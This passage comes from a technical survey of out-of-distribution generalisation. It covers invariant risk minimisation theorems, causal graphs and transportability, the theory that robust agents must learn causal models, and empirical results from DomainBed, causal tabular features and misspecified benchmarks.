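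Theorem 6.1, in the simplified version where all the σ_e² are 1, makes this precise. For any ε > 1, let

p = exp(−k·min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

Some representation then has these properties:

- IRM's penalty, averaged over the training environments, is at most of order p²(Ck + M), where C depends only on ε and M is the average squared length of the training means.
- The predictor matches the intended one on at least a fraction 1 − p of the training data, and ERM on the rest.

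If the mean of a test environment is at least (√ε + δ)√k away from every training mean and its negative, for some δ > 0, then the predictor matches ERM on at least a fraction 1 − q of the test data, where q = 2m·exp(−δ²)/(δ√π).

For example, if k = 100, m = 10 and ε = 2, then p is about 4 in a million, so the predictor would differ from the intended one on only about four images in a training set of a million. With δ = 3, q is about 0.05%, and the test mean must be at least 44 units from the training means. The formula for q is conservative, since bounding the Gaussian tails directly gives a probability below 1 in 100,000 at a distance of 19 units. For comparison, an image's environmental features typically lie about 10 units from their own mean.

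Agreement with ERM is harmful if the environmental features reverse their meaning. The theorem's last part assumes that ERM's weights b on these features are reasonably good in each training environment, meaning that b·μ_e ≥ 2(1 − γ)|μ_e|² for some γ between 0 and 1 (γ may be 0). Suppose that the test mean is −Σaₑμₑ, for coefficients with

Σaₑ|μₑ|² ≥ (|μ_c|²/σ_c² + |log(η/(1 − η))|/2 + s_ERM)/(1 − γ),

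where s_ERM is the standard deviation of ERM's score given the label. The error rate in the test environment is then above 97.5% − q.

Kamath and colleagues object that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise the training environments. The theorem allows the training environments to be close to each other, but it requires the test environment to be far from all of them. The training data therefore contain almost no information about the region where the predictor goes wrong, much as in the example of the room whose vent opened only beyond the observed range.

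The theorem shows that a bad predictor with a tiny penalty exists, but it doesn't show that training a neural network would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that IRM may often favor this predictor over the intended one, because it has lower error on the few training points outside the balls. With so few such points, the gain is tiny, so the network's architecture and the training procedure probably have more influence on which predictor training finds. The theorem does rule out a guarantee based only on low training error and a low penalty.

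### Recovering the causal variables

Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* that invariance alone is not enough to reveal the causal variables behind the pixels. A researcher who had these variables could work out which of them a future intervention will change.

In this model, the unobserved variables Z = (Z₁, …, Z_d) include the causes of Y, and Y causes none of them. The learner observes Y and X = g(Z), where g never maps two different values of Z to the same X. Interventions can set all the Z variables to any values, but they leave g and the mechanism that generates Y unchanged. The learner looks for a representation and an output function that minimise the worst-case squared error over all these interventions. Recovering Z means finding its components up to order and scale.

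The combined predictor, which recovers Z and then applies the target's structural function, is unique for every X that g can produce. But the two steps are not individually unique. Applying any invertible transformation to Z in the representation and undoing it in the output function leaves the predictions and the worst-case error unchanged, so Z can't be distinguished from the transformed variables (Theorem 1).

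Assuming that the target's structural function is linear hardly helps (Theorem 2). Suppose that X is a photograph of two control dials with settings Z₁ and Z₂, and that Y = Z₁ + Z₂ + noise. A representation could return A = Z₁ + Z₂ and B = (Z₁ − Z₂)³ instead. Then Y = A + noise is still linear, and A and B together determine both settings, but neither A nor B corresponds to a single dial. Linearity constrains only one direction of the representation, and the others can be distorted in any way that keeps the representation invertible.

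As Bing and colleagues acknowledge, this impossibility does not harm robust prediction, because only the combined predictor matters. But the uniqueness result assumes interventions of every strength on all the variables. With finitely many training environments, the predictor must still extrapolate, because the unknown g usually makes the combined function nonlinear even if the target's structural function is linear.

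Other methods recover the causal variables by using more information, such as which variable each intervention changed or how the variables evolve over time. Bing and colleagues propose assuming that g is linear and adding further constraints, such as sparsity, because an invertible transformation could still mix the variables if linearity were the only assumption.

The guarantee by Yi and colleagues for concept modulation models (2026) likewise depends on knowledge that invariance in the training data doesn't supply.

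### Extra constraints and learned environments

The false solutions of IRMv1 in the two-bit example are easy to remove. V-REx, a method by Krueger and colleagues, penalises differences in error between environments. For any predictor that satisfies IRMv1's equation, the mean squared error is

1 − u(1 − α − β) − v(β − α),

which changes with β unless u = v. If a researcher requires equal errors as well as a zero penalty, only the two invariant predictors remain among those that change sign with both bits. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) combines these two constraints and analyses them on the same two-bit problem.

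The extra constraint can penalise good predictors, because some have unequal errors across environments. In the first version of the heated room, the heater's error was 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so V-REx would penalise the causal predictor. The constraint also doesn't solve the problem of too few environments. In the cows and camels example, the predictor based on shape and background is right equally often in both countries, so it passes. Rosenfeld and colleagues derive versions of their theorems, including the nonlinear one, for V-REx and several similar methods.

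The other obvious remedy is to train on more varied environments, but someone has to provide them. In *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025) generate them by transforming the training data, for instance by recolouring or rotating images. Their method learns a probability distribution over these transformations together with the predictor, and it can use the penalty from IRM, V-REx or other methods. Because the same minimisation trains the predictor and chooses the environments, it tends to favour environments with low error. To counteract this, a further penalty keeps the learned distribution close to one the researcher fixed in advance.

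The guarantee covers new mixtures of the same transformations. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss under a new mixture G is, with high probability, at most the sum of the average training loss, a term for the complexity of the learned model, and √(ρ/2). Here ρ is an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of G from the learned distribution, which measures how much the two differ. The bound holds whichever robustness penalty the method uses, and it doesn't require the predictor to be invariant.

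The guarantee is informative only for mixtures close to the learned distribution. If the future consists of a single environment to which the learned distribution gave probability 50%, the divergence is ln 2 and the last term is 0.59. If that probability is 10%, the last term is 1.07, which is larger than the maximum possible loss, so the guarantee rules out no possible loss. The divergence is infinite for an environment that none of the transformations can produce.

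Matymov and colleagues report better worst-case accuracy on standard benchmarks, which is plausible if the transformations include the relevant change. On Coloured MNIST, recolouring at any strength can produce the test environment's reversed colours during training. But the researcher has to know that colour may change, and can't tell from the two original training environments that nothing else will.

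## Knowing which mechanisms can change

Researchers can use a causal graph to specify exactly which parts of a system may change, such as the colours in Coloured MNIST. They draw an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences and mark every mechanism that may differ in a future environment. If the arrows and marks are correct, they give a guarantee of robustness that the training data alone could not.

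### Reading safe inputs off the graph

Suppose that the thermometer in the heated room hangs by a window, where the sun warms the thermometer but not the room:

Y = X₁ + N_Y
X₂ = Y + X₃ + N₂

X₁ is the heater's output, Y the temperature, X₂ the thermometer reading and X₃ the sun's effect on the thermometer. X₁, X₃ and the noise terms are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. The graph is X₁ → Y → X₂ ← X₃.

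A mark is an extra node with an arrow to the variable whose mechanism may change. It represents whatever differs between environments. An input set is safe if it separates the target from every mark, in a sense known as d-separation. A path is any chain of arrows between two nodes, whatever direction the arrows point in. A variable on the path is a collider if both neighbouring arrows point into it, as they do at X₂ between Y and X₃. A set of inputs blocks a path in either of two cases:

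- The path contains a non-collider that is in the set.
- The path contains a collider that is not in the set and has no descendant in the set.

The set separates the target from a mark if it blocks every path between them.

Colliders need their own rule because knowing a common effect makes its causes informative about each other. Sun and room temperature are independent, but once you know that the thermometer reads high, learning that the sun is strong makes a warm room less likely.

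Separation implies that the target is independent of the mark given the inputs, so the target's conditional distribution given the inputs is the same in every environment that the marks allow. Tests of invariance check for the same independence, but only in the training environments. The guarantee from separation doesn't require faithfulness, because it uses only independences that the graph implies.

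This table applies the rule to two different marks:

| Inputs used | Best prediction | Squared error | Safe if X₂'s mechanism may change? | Safe if only X₃'s distribution may change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | X₁ | 1 | yes | yes |
| X₁ and X₂ | (2X₁ + X₂)/3 | 0.67 | no | no |
| X₂ and X₃ | 2(X₂ − X₃)/3 | 0.67 | no | yes |
| all three | (X₁ + X₂ − X₃)/2 | 0.5 | no | yes |

If the thermometer's mechanism may change, the mark points directly at X₂. This makes X₂ a collider between Y and the mark, so any set that contains X₂ is unsafe. The best safe predictor uses only the heater and has an error of 1.

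If only the sunlight may change, the path from the mark runs through X₃ to X₂ and to Y. Including X₃ blocks this path, so using all three inputs is safe and gives an error of 0.5. Leaving X₃ out while keeping X₂ opens the path. If the mean of X₃ rises by 6, the prediction (2X₁ + X₂)/3 is too high by 2 on average, and its error rises from 0.67 to 4.67.

The training data can be the same in both cases. If the training environments varied only the heater's output, {X₁}, {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₂, X₃} would all pass every test of invariance. The right choice among them depends on what the researcher asserts may change later.

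Under this rule, a mark on Y makes every input set unsafe, because no input lies between the mark and Y. Separation guarantees that the conditional distribution stays the same, but the training data may not be enough to learn that distribution at new input values.

### Transporting results to another population

Marked graphs come from research on when a finding in one population holds in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call the marked graph a selection diagram. They define transportability as a licence to transfer causal effects found by experiment in one population to another where only observation is possible. They complain that the literature mostly lists threats to generalisation and rarely gives conditions under which it is valid. Explicit assumptions invite criticism, they write, so researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions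 in private".

*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) compares causal diagrams that differ in which variable is marked as a source of difference between populations. Suppose a trial in one city finds that a treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points among younger patients and 30 among older ones. Half the patients are older, so the average effect is 20 points. In a second city, 80% are older. If the diagram marks only age as differing between the cities, the researcher can reweight the two effects by the second city's age mix and predict an average effect of 26 points.

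Now suppose the records show only whether a patient has retired. In the first city the older patients are exactly the retired ones, so the trial again finds effects of 10 and 30 points. In the second city 80% of patients have retired, but only because people there retire earlier, so the mark now belongs on retirement. The ages are the same in both cities and retirement has no effect on recovery, so the effect in the second city is still 20 points. Reweighting would wrongly give 26, although the numbers in the records are the same as before.

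In general, researchers try to rewrite the effect in the second population using the do-calculus, a set of three rules for manipulating expressions about interventions. The effect is transportable if they can reach an expression in which the marks appear only in terms without interventions, because they can estimate those terms by observing the second population. According to *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, this criterion is necessary and sufficient for transporting the effect of a treatment on an outcome, and a graphical procedure finds the formula whenever one exists.

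### When no useful input set is safe

Transportability usually assumes some data from the new population. In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018) look for a predictor that works without such data. Their medical example has no useful safe set.

A hospital wants to diagnose lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which nobody recorded, raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, for which doctors prescribe aspirin. Prescription policies vary between hospitals, so the mark is on aspirin. Aspirin is then a collider between smoking and the mark, so using it as an input opens a path from the mark through smoking to lung cancer. Using chest pain also opens this path, because chest pain is a descendant of aspirin. The only safe choice is to use neither input, which gives every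 patient the same probability of cancer.

Subbaswamy and colleagues' solution, graph surgery, is to predict as if someone had assigned aspirin from outside, which removes the arrows into it. The probability of cancer is then proportional to

P(cancer) · P(chest pain | cancer, aspirin).

Neither factor depends on how doctors prescribe aspirin, and the training data determine both.

Suppose that half the patients smoke, that 20% of smokers and 2% of others have lung cancer, and that among aspirin users chest pain is eight times as likely with cancer as without. The training hospital gives aspirin to 90% of smokers and 10% of others, while a second hospital does the reverse. For a patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain, these are the probabilities of cancer:

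| Method | Training hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| True probability given aspirin and pain | 64% | 24% |
| Ordinary prediction learned in training | 64% | 64% |
| Graph surgery | 50% | 50% |

The surgery estimate is stable, but it isn't the true probability in either hospital. It would be correct in a hospital where doctors prescribed aspirin without regard to smoking. Recording smoking would be better, because smoking, aspirin and chest pain are safe predictors when used together. This patient's probability would then be 67% if they smoke and 14% if they don't, in both hospitals.

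Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that graph surgery finds stable predictors in strictly more situations than a search for safe input sets. But hidden variables can make it impossible to compute the required distribution from the training data. This would happen if an unrecorded illness led to both aspirin prescriptions and chest pain. The existing ID algorithm determines from the graph whether the computation is possible.

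### Bounding the error

Even if the graph doesn't determine a predictor's future error, it may still limit how large that error can be. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) calculates the largest error compatible with the training data and the marks. It assigns one causal model to each training environment and one to the future environment. The training models must reproduce the data, and any two models must share every mechanism that has no mark between their environments. The bound is the largest error the predictor has in the future model, across all collections of models that meet these requirements.

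There are infinitely many possible models, but for discrete variables, searching a simple family of them is enough. In these canonical models, each observed variable is paired with a random variable that selects the function used to compute the observed variable from its parents. A binary variable with one binary parent has four possible functions: always 0, always 1, copy the parent or reverse it. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that searching only this family gives the exact bound over all possible models (Theorem 1).

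One of their examples has ten binary causes of Y. Y is 1 if an odd number of the causes are 1, except that a hidden variable U reverses the result 20% of the time. A variable W copies U with an error rate of 1% in one training environment and 2% in the other. Another variable, Z, copies Y 90% of the time and W otherwise. The marks are on the ten causes and on W. The equations imply these error rates:

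| Predictor | Errors in training | Largest future error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten causes and W | 1% and 2% | 100% |
| Ten causes | 20% and 20% | 20% |
| Z | 4.5% and 5% | 10% |

The ten causes are a safe set, but Z is not, because its relation to Y changes with the causes and with W. Z is wrong only when it copies W and W differs from Y, which happens at most 10% of the time. So Z, a descendant of the target that fails the separation rule, has a lower worst-case error than the causal predictor. Z is the better choice for researchers who care about error rather than invariance for its own sake.

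For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent the mechanisms by neural networks and search for the worst case by gradient-based optimisation. In this example, the search found a largest error of about 90% for the ten causes with W and 5% for Z, both below the true maximum. The theorem guarantees that the error will not exceed the exact maximum, but a search that stops too early underestimates that maximum.

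They also use the search to train predictors. Their method finds the worst environment for the current predictor, adds data from that environment and retrains. On Coloured MNIST, with colour marked in the graph, the predictor initially relied on colour. The search then produced an environment with the colours reversed, and training on both environments led the predictor to use the digit. The predictor's worst-case error was about 25%, the lowest possible, compared with estimates of 95% for ERM, 65% for IRM and 90% for a method that minimises the largest error among the training environments. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't even-handed, because only their method received the marked graph.

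### Where the graph comes from

These guarantees depend on having the correct graph, and data from a single environment usually fit several graphs. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives the example of a chain X → Y → W with linear effects and Gaussian noise. The same joint distribution also fits X ← Y → W and X ← Y ← W. Intervening on X changes W in the original chain but not in the other two graphs.

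In the room with the window, we can tell from the conditional independences in the data that temperature and sun both influence the thermometer, but not whether the heater warms the room or responds to its temperature. If someone sets the heater, X₁, to 10 by hand, the average temperature is 10 in the first case and 0 in the second, so any single prediction of this average is off by at least 5 in one of them.

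Further assumptions can settle the direction. Ni reviews methods that rely on non-Gaussian noise, on nonlinear effects with additive noise, or on equal noise variances. If the noise variances are equal, for example, the variable with the smallest variance has no parents and so starts the chain. But whether they are equal depends on the units of measurement. Recording one temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius multiplies its variance by 3.24 and can change the inferred graph.

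Experiments provide stronger evidence. In the mid-2000s, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines worked out how many are needed to determine the whole graph. If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough for N variables when N is greater than 2. If an experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, about log₂N are enough, plus one round without intervention. For 1,000 variables, that is 999 experiments in the first case and 11 in the second.

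The smaller number comes from assigning each variable a different binary number and having experiment k randomise the variables whose k-th digit is 1. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them but not the other. Randomising a variable removes the causal arrows into it, so any direct dependence that remains between the two must run from the randomised variable to the other.

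These counts assume faithfulness, enough data to detect every independence correctly, and no hidden common causes, feedback loops or selection effects in the sample. They also require randomisation that completely replaces a variable's usual mechanism. Most invariance studies use environments that don't meet this requirement, such as ten hospitals where no variable was randomised.

Even a perfect set of experiments reveals only which variables affect which others. It can show that the thermometer responds to the sun, but not whether someone will replace the thermometer next year. Identifying which mechanisms can change requires knowledge of what people or nature may do later.

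### Low regret requires a causal model

Perhaps a learner could adapt to future changes without knowing the graph, by relying on some other regularity. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that this is impossible if the set of changes is large enough. Their theorem is about an agent that chooses a decision to maximise a utility, which includes a predictor that tries to minimise its error. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy, meaning the best rule for choosing decisions from what the agent observes. The theorem makes these assumptions:

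- The environment consists of variables with finitely many values, and it includes all their common causes. The agent may observe only some of them.
- The agent's decision doesn't influence any environment variable that affects the utility.
- The best policy depends on the distribution of the environment, so no single policy is always optimal.
- The shifts include every local intervention, which changes a variable's value without reference to the other variables, for instance by fixing or shifting it. They also include all random mixtures of these interventions, and the removal of some of the agent's observations.
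- The agent learns which shift has occurred, and whoever reconstructs the causal model knows the utility function.

If the agent acts optimally under every such shift, its policies determine, for almost all environments, the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that influence the utility (Theorem 1). "Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as when a variable affects only the variance of the utility and so never changes the best decision.

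The proof reconstructs the model from the points where the agent changes its decision. Suppose a heater is on or off and a room is warm or cold. The agent guesses whether the room is warm or cold, without observing anything, and gets utility 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability that the room is warm when someone switches the heater on. If the agent guesses "warm" under this intervention, p must be above 1/2, but its exact value is still unknown.

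We can mix two interventions that both switch the heater on. The first, used with probability q, leaves the room alone, and the second forces it to be cold. The room is warm with probability qp, so the best guess changes from "cold" to "warm" when q reaches 1/(2p). If the agent changes its guess at q = 0.625, p must be 0.8. Repeating this with the heater off gives a second probability, and if the two differ, the heater influences the room. In larger models, the proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back through their causes.

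For small δ, an agent with regret δ gives an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to δ (Theorem 2). In the example, an agent with regret up to 0.05 can change its guess anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, which puts p between 0.76 and 0.84. Weak causal effects may then be undetectable. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret (Theorem 3).

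### Objections and extensions

*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that the agent receives the intervention directly as an input. A real agent must detect changes through senses that are themselves part of the world. Richens and Everitt argue that adapting to known shifts is easier than adapting to unknown ones, so the harder task requires everything the easier one does. Their argument is sound for an agent that achieves low regret, but an agent with poor senses may not, and the theorem then implies nothing about what that agent has learned.

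The post also calls the term "world model" misleading. The theorem shows that an outsider could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's behaviour, not that the agent contains or uses one. This distinction matters much less for claims about training data than for claims about how agents think, because the data must contain the necessary information whatever form the agent stores it in.

The restriction on the agent's decisions excludes most tasks in which the agent acts on the world, such as controlling a robot. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version of the result without this restriction and applies it to sequences of decisions under partial observation. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt, 2025) and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also study what capable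 agents must have learned.

### What a few environments can deliver

A learning method can guarantee low regret under all the shifts in the theorem only if its data determine the causal model, at least approximately. When a few training environments leave several quite different causal models possible, no method can make that guarantee. Richens and Everitt draw this conclusion for transfer learning, where a model trained in some environments has to work in others. In their example, the data come from one joint distribution of features and labels, which in general doesn't determine whether the labels cause the features or the reverse.

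Including the intervention in the predictor's input doesn't remove the problem. In the room with the window, the input could specify that someone will set the heater to 10 and still not determine whether the predicted temperature should be 10 or 0.

Some useful guarantees are still possible under the theorem, because low regret in every environment is a stricter standard than low worst-case error. Predicting from the heater alone gives the lowest worst-case error if the thermometer may change arbitrarily. But when the thermometer is undisturbed, this predictor's regret is 0.5, because using all three inputs would halve the error. Avoiding that regret requires knowing how the thermometer works and when to trust it. A researcher who wants only the worst-case guarantee can ignore the thermometer and needs to know only the target's parents and structural function.

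The theorem's class of shifts is also larger than the class most invariance methods are designed to cover. The mixture in the proof forces the room to be cold, which is an intervention on the target. If the agent only had to handle interventions on the heater, its guesses in that example would not determine p. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts still requires some causal knowledge, though less than the full model, but leave open how much each smaller class requires.

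## What tests on real data show

The earlier examples prove that invariant predictors can fail under new interventions, but they don't show how often real environments differ in ways that cause this. To find out, researchers train predictors in some real environments and test them in others. In most of these comparisons, methods that look for invariance or causes have done no better than ERM.

### DomainBed

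*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods, including ERM and IRM, on seven image datasets, and released the methods and datasets as a test suite called DomainBed. Two of the datasets, Coloured MNIST and a version of the same digits rotated by different angles, are artificial. In the other five, the environments arose naturally. In PACS, for example, they are paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches, and in Terra Incognita they are places where automatic cameras photograph wild animals.

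Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each environment in turn, trained on the others and measured accuracy in the held-out one. For every method, they tried 20 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. They ran the whole study three times and trained 45,900 neural networks in total.

Someone has to choose among the 20 combinations, and this choice also requires an assumption about the test environment. They compared three rules:

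- *Training validation:* choose the combination with the highest accuracy on cases set aside from the training environments. This assumes that the test environment resembles them.
- *Leave-one-out:* leave out each training environment in turn, and choose the combination with the highest average accuracy in the omitted ones. This assumes that training and test environments come from the same distribution over environments.
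- *Test validation:* choose the combination with the highest accuracy on cases from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to compare methods, because it uses data that should be unavailable.

These are the accuracies in the held-out environments:

| Selection rule | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Best method, all datasets | ERM, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST |
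|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test validation | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. IRM was slightly ahead of ERM only with test validation, and only because of Coloured MNIST. On the other six datasets, its average was 1.8 points lower.

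An average accuracy of 52% on Coloured MNIST probably includes one severe failure. When the training data include the environment with reversed colours, colour is of little use overall, so ERM has to use the digits' shapes and can reach about 75%. When that environment is held out, a predictor that relies on colour gets only 10%. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53%. IRM avoided this failure only when its settings were chosen using the test environment.

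ERM's strong results partly reflect careful engineering. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier studies, tuned it, and randomly cropped and recoloured the training images. Their ERM reached 85.7% accuracy on PACS, compared with 84.5% for the best method in the earlier literature. They acknowledge that other methods might also gain from these techniques.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also remark that in every dataset except Coloured MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably gives no information about how images relate to labels. For example, a cartoon of a dog still shows a dog. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a diversity shift, the test inputs come from a region that training didn't cover, while the process that generates the data stays the same. In a correlation shift, a spurious correlation from the training data changes or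 reverses. By Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's description, six of the seven datasets mainly contain diversity shifts, whereas IRM's motivating example is a correlation shift.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) still cites several studies as evidence that no proposed method consistently beats ERM on DomainBed or on WILDS, a collection of medical, satellite and other datasets with real-world shifts.

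Some evidence does favor invariance. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) presents a causally motivated method that had higher accuracy in the worst environment than the other methods tested, though its average accuracy was only competitive with theirs. Worst-environment accuracy is closer than average accuracy to what the theory of invariance guarantees. But *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) concludes from its experiments that representations with the same distribution in all environments are neither necessary nor sufficient for good results in new environments.

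### Causal features in tabular data

DomainBed doesn't test causal predictors directly, because nobody knows whether IRM found any causes in the images. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, ran a more direct test in 2024. They used 16 classification tasks on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The inputs were named features such as age and education, so Nastl and Hardt could use existing research to judge which ones were causes. They defined three groups:

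- *Causal* features almost certainly influence the target, and influence in the other direction is hard to argue.
- *Arguably causal* features include the causal ones and any others that plausibly influence the target, even if the target may also influence them.
- *Anti-causal* features are almost certainly effects of the target.

The diabetes prediction dataset has 25 features. Nastl and Hardt classified four as causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The 17 arguably causal features also include obesity and diet, which affect the risk of diabetes but may change after a diagnosis. Six, such as high blood pressure and heart disease, are anti-causal.

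Most of the tasks and their environments came from TableShift, an existing benchmark. In the diabetes task, the environments are racial groups. Nastl and Hardt trained models only on cases from the training environments and used other cases from those environments to choose settings. They then tested the models both on further cases from the training environments and on cases from new ones. They found that:

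- Models with all features had the highest accuracy in both training and new environments in all 16 tasks, within statistical error.
- Arguably causal features did at least as well as causal features in all 16 tasks, again within statistical error.
- In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common label.
- In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less between training and new environments with all features than with causal features. Causal features had the smaller fall only for hospital mortality, where the models predicted the most common label.
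- In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments.

These differences vary widely between tasks. In the diabetes task, the accuracies in new environments are all within about one percentage point of each other, including the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. In an income prediction task, they range from roughly 60% to 80%.

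IRM and similar methods did no better than ordinary models that used the arguably causal features on the eight tasks with enough training environments to run them. Nastl and Hardt also ran ICP on six tasks, and it identified causes in only one, perhaps because the environments changed too little.

To check their classification, they removed causal features one at a time and also drew 500 random feature sets for each task. Almost no set did better than the full set of features. The exception was the task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. The random sets that did better on this task all left out the skill the question tested, although that skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer.

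### Why causal features did worse

Nastl and Hardt don't claim to have refuted the theory. Its guarantee holds only if the model uses all the target's parents, and their conservative selection deliberately left out features whose causal role was doubtful. For hospital mortality, they classified only five of 7,491 features as causal, and those five are unlikely to include every cause of death. The arguably causal features approximate the parents better, but they may include effects of the target, and the dataset may lack some causes.

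*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reexamined three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-features predictors. It looked at concept shift, a change in how a feature relates to the target between environments. Many of the largest shifts occurred in features that Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal or arguably causal, such as race in the income task. Many other features shifted little or not at all. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the causal labels were wrong or that hidden common causes were present, and that the all-features models did well because they could use the stable features.

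The second half of this explanation is convincing, but the first half leaves out another possibility. Under the theory, the target's relation to all its parents together is stable, but its relation to a single parent can still change when the other parents change. In the earlier example from Parulekar and colleagues, the slope of Y on its parent X₂ alone depended on the mechanism of X₃.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation with y = ax + s·b·r + noise, where x is the causal feature and r stands for the others. They trained with s = 1 and tested with s = 1 and s = −1. If a and b are 1, and x, a single feature r and the noise are independent with variance 1, these are the mean squared errors:

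| Features used | Error at s = 1 | Error at s = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| x and r | 1 | 5 |
| x | 2 | 2 |

The simulation shows why the causal feature predicts better only if the other relation changes enough. But as a structural equation, this formula makes r a cause of y, so changing s changes the mechanism that produces y. The simulation illustrates how relying on an unstable relation can harm prediction, but it doesn't show that the unstable features in real data are the non-causal ones.

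Effects of the target can be very stable predictors. *Epigenetic clocks* estimate a person's age from chemical marks on DNA. Age influences the marks, but the marks can't influence how much time has passed, so a rule that allowed only causes of the target as predictors would exclude all the marks. According to *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, the clock developed by Steve Horvath nevertheless works well in many external groups of people. It has done less well for some ethnic groups that were not in its training data.

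Nastl and Hardt suggest that real environments may often differ in a harmless way. They argue that the same classifier is best in any two environments that are positive reweightings of each other. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs, but not in general if they can also depend on the label. The environments of Coloured MNIST are reweightings of each other in this broader sense, and their best classifiers differ.

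The target's own mechanism may also vary. Nastl and Hardt mention research suggesting that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. If such variation is common, as they think, the causal predictor is not guaranteed to be robust even when researchers have identified the causes correctly.

### Benchmarks that reward spurious features

The tests may also lack the shifts that invariance methods were designed to handle. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) call a benchmark misspecified if it is supposed to test robustness to spurious correlations but those correlations do not change in a way that harms accuracy. A model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well on such a benchmark.

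To see how this happens, let y be 1 for cows and −1 for camels, in equal numbers. A feature for the animal's shape has mean y and variance 1 everywhere. A feature for the background also has variance 1, with mean y in training and mean m·y in the test environment. A classifier adds the shape to w times the background and guesses "cow" if the sum is positive. Its accuracy depends on w and m:

| Weight w on the background | Training | Test, m = 0.5 | Test, m = −1 |
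|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 87% | 67% |
| 1 | 92% | 86% | 50% |

With m = 0.5, the link between animal and background is half as strong as in training, but using the background still improves accuracy. The classifier with w = 1 does worse than the one that ignores the background only when m falls below about 0.41. A benchmark with m = 0.5 would therefore give higher scores to classifiers that use the background, the feature that invariance methods try to remove.

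Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. When these conditions hold, models with higher accuracy in the training environments do not tend to have higher accuracy in the test environment. That tendency, known as accuracy on the line, is therefore a sign that a dataset is misspecified as a test of such reliance. Most of the leading datasets they examined showed it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS.

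Stanford HAI also describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in medical images. The model learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so it could miss patients who had not yet been treated. It might still pass a test on images from another hospital if treated patients there also had tubes.

Failing to find accuracy on the line is weaker evidence than finding it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features can also break the pattern, so a benchmark without it may have a problem with its labels.

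Averages can also hide harmful shifts. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* introduces a method that searches test sets for groups of examples where accuracy on the line does not hold, and finds such groups in widely used benchmarks. Such a search can find groups by chance, but these shared recognisable content, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

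*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a related reason why results differ between benchmarks. Methods that compare environments or groups do well when the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly, as colour does in Coloured MNIST, but have more difficulty with the subtle, high-dimensional shifts typical of DomainBed. Even on Coloured MNIST, the gain over ERM can be small. In the paper's own version with 500 training images, IRM reached 72% accuracy in the test environment and ERM 69%, compared with 82% for training on grey images. With 2,000 images, IRM reached 91%, ERM 90% and training on grey images 93%.

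These benchmarks can't show an advantage for invariance because they are misspecified, but that doesn't mean harmful shifts are common elsewhere. If most datasets with natural environments lack such shifts, that is weak evidence that the shifts are rare, since the benchmark builders did not choose environments at random. Even a rare reversal can still do harm in medicine.

### Intensive care in many hospitals

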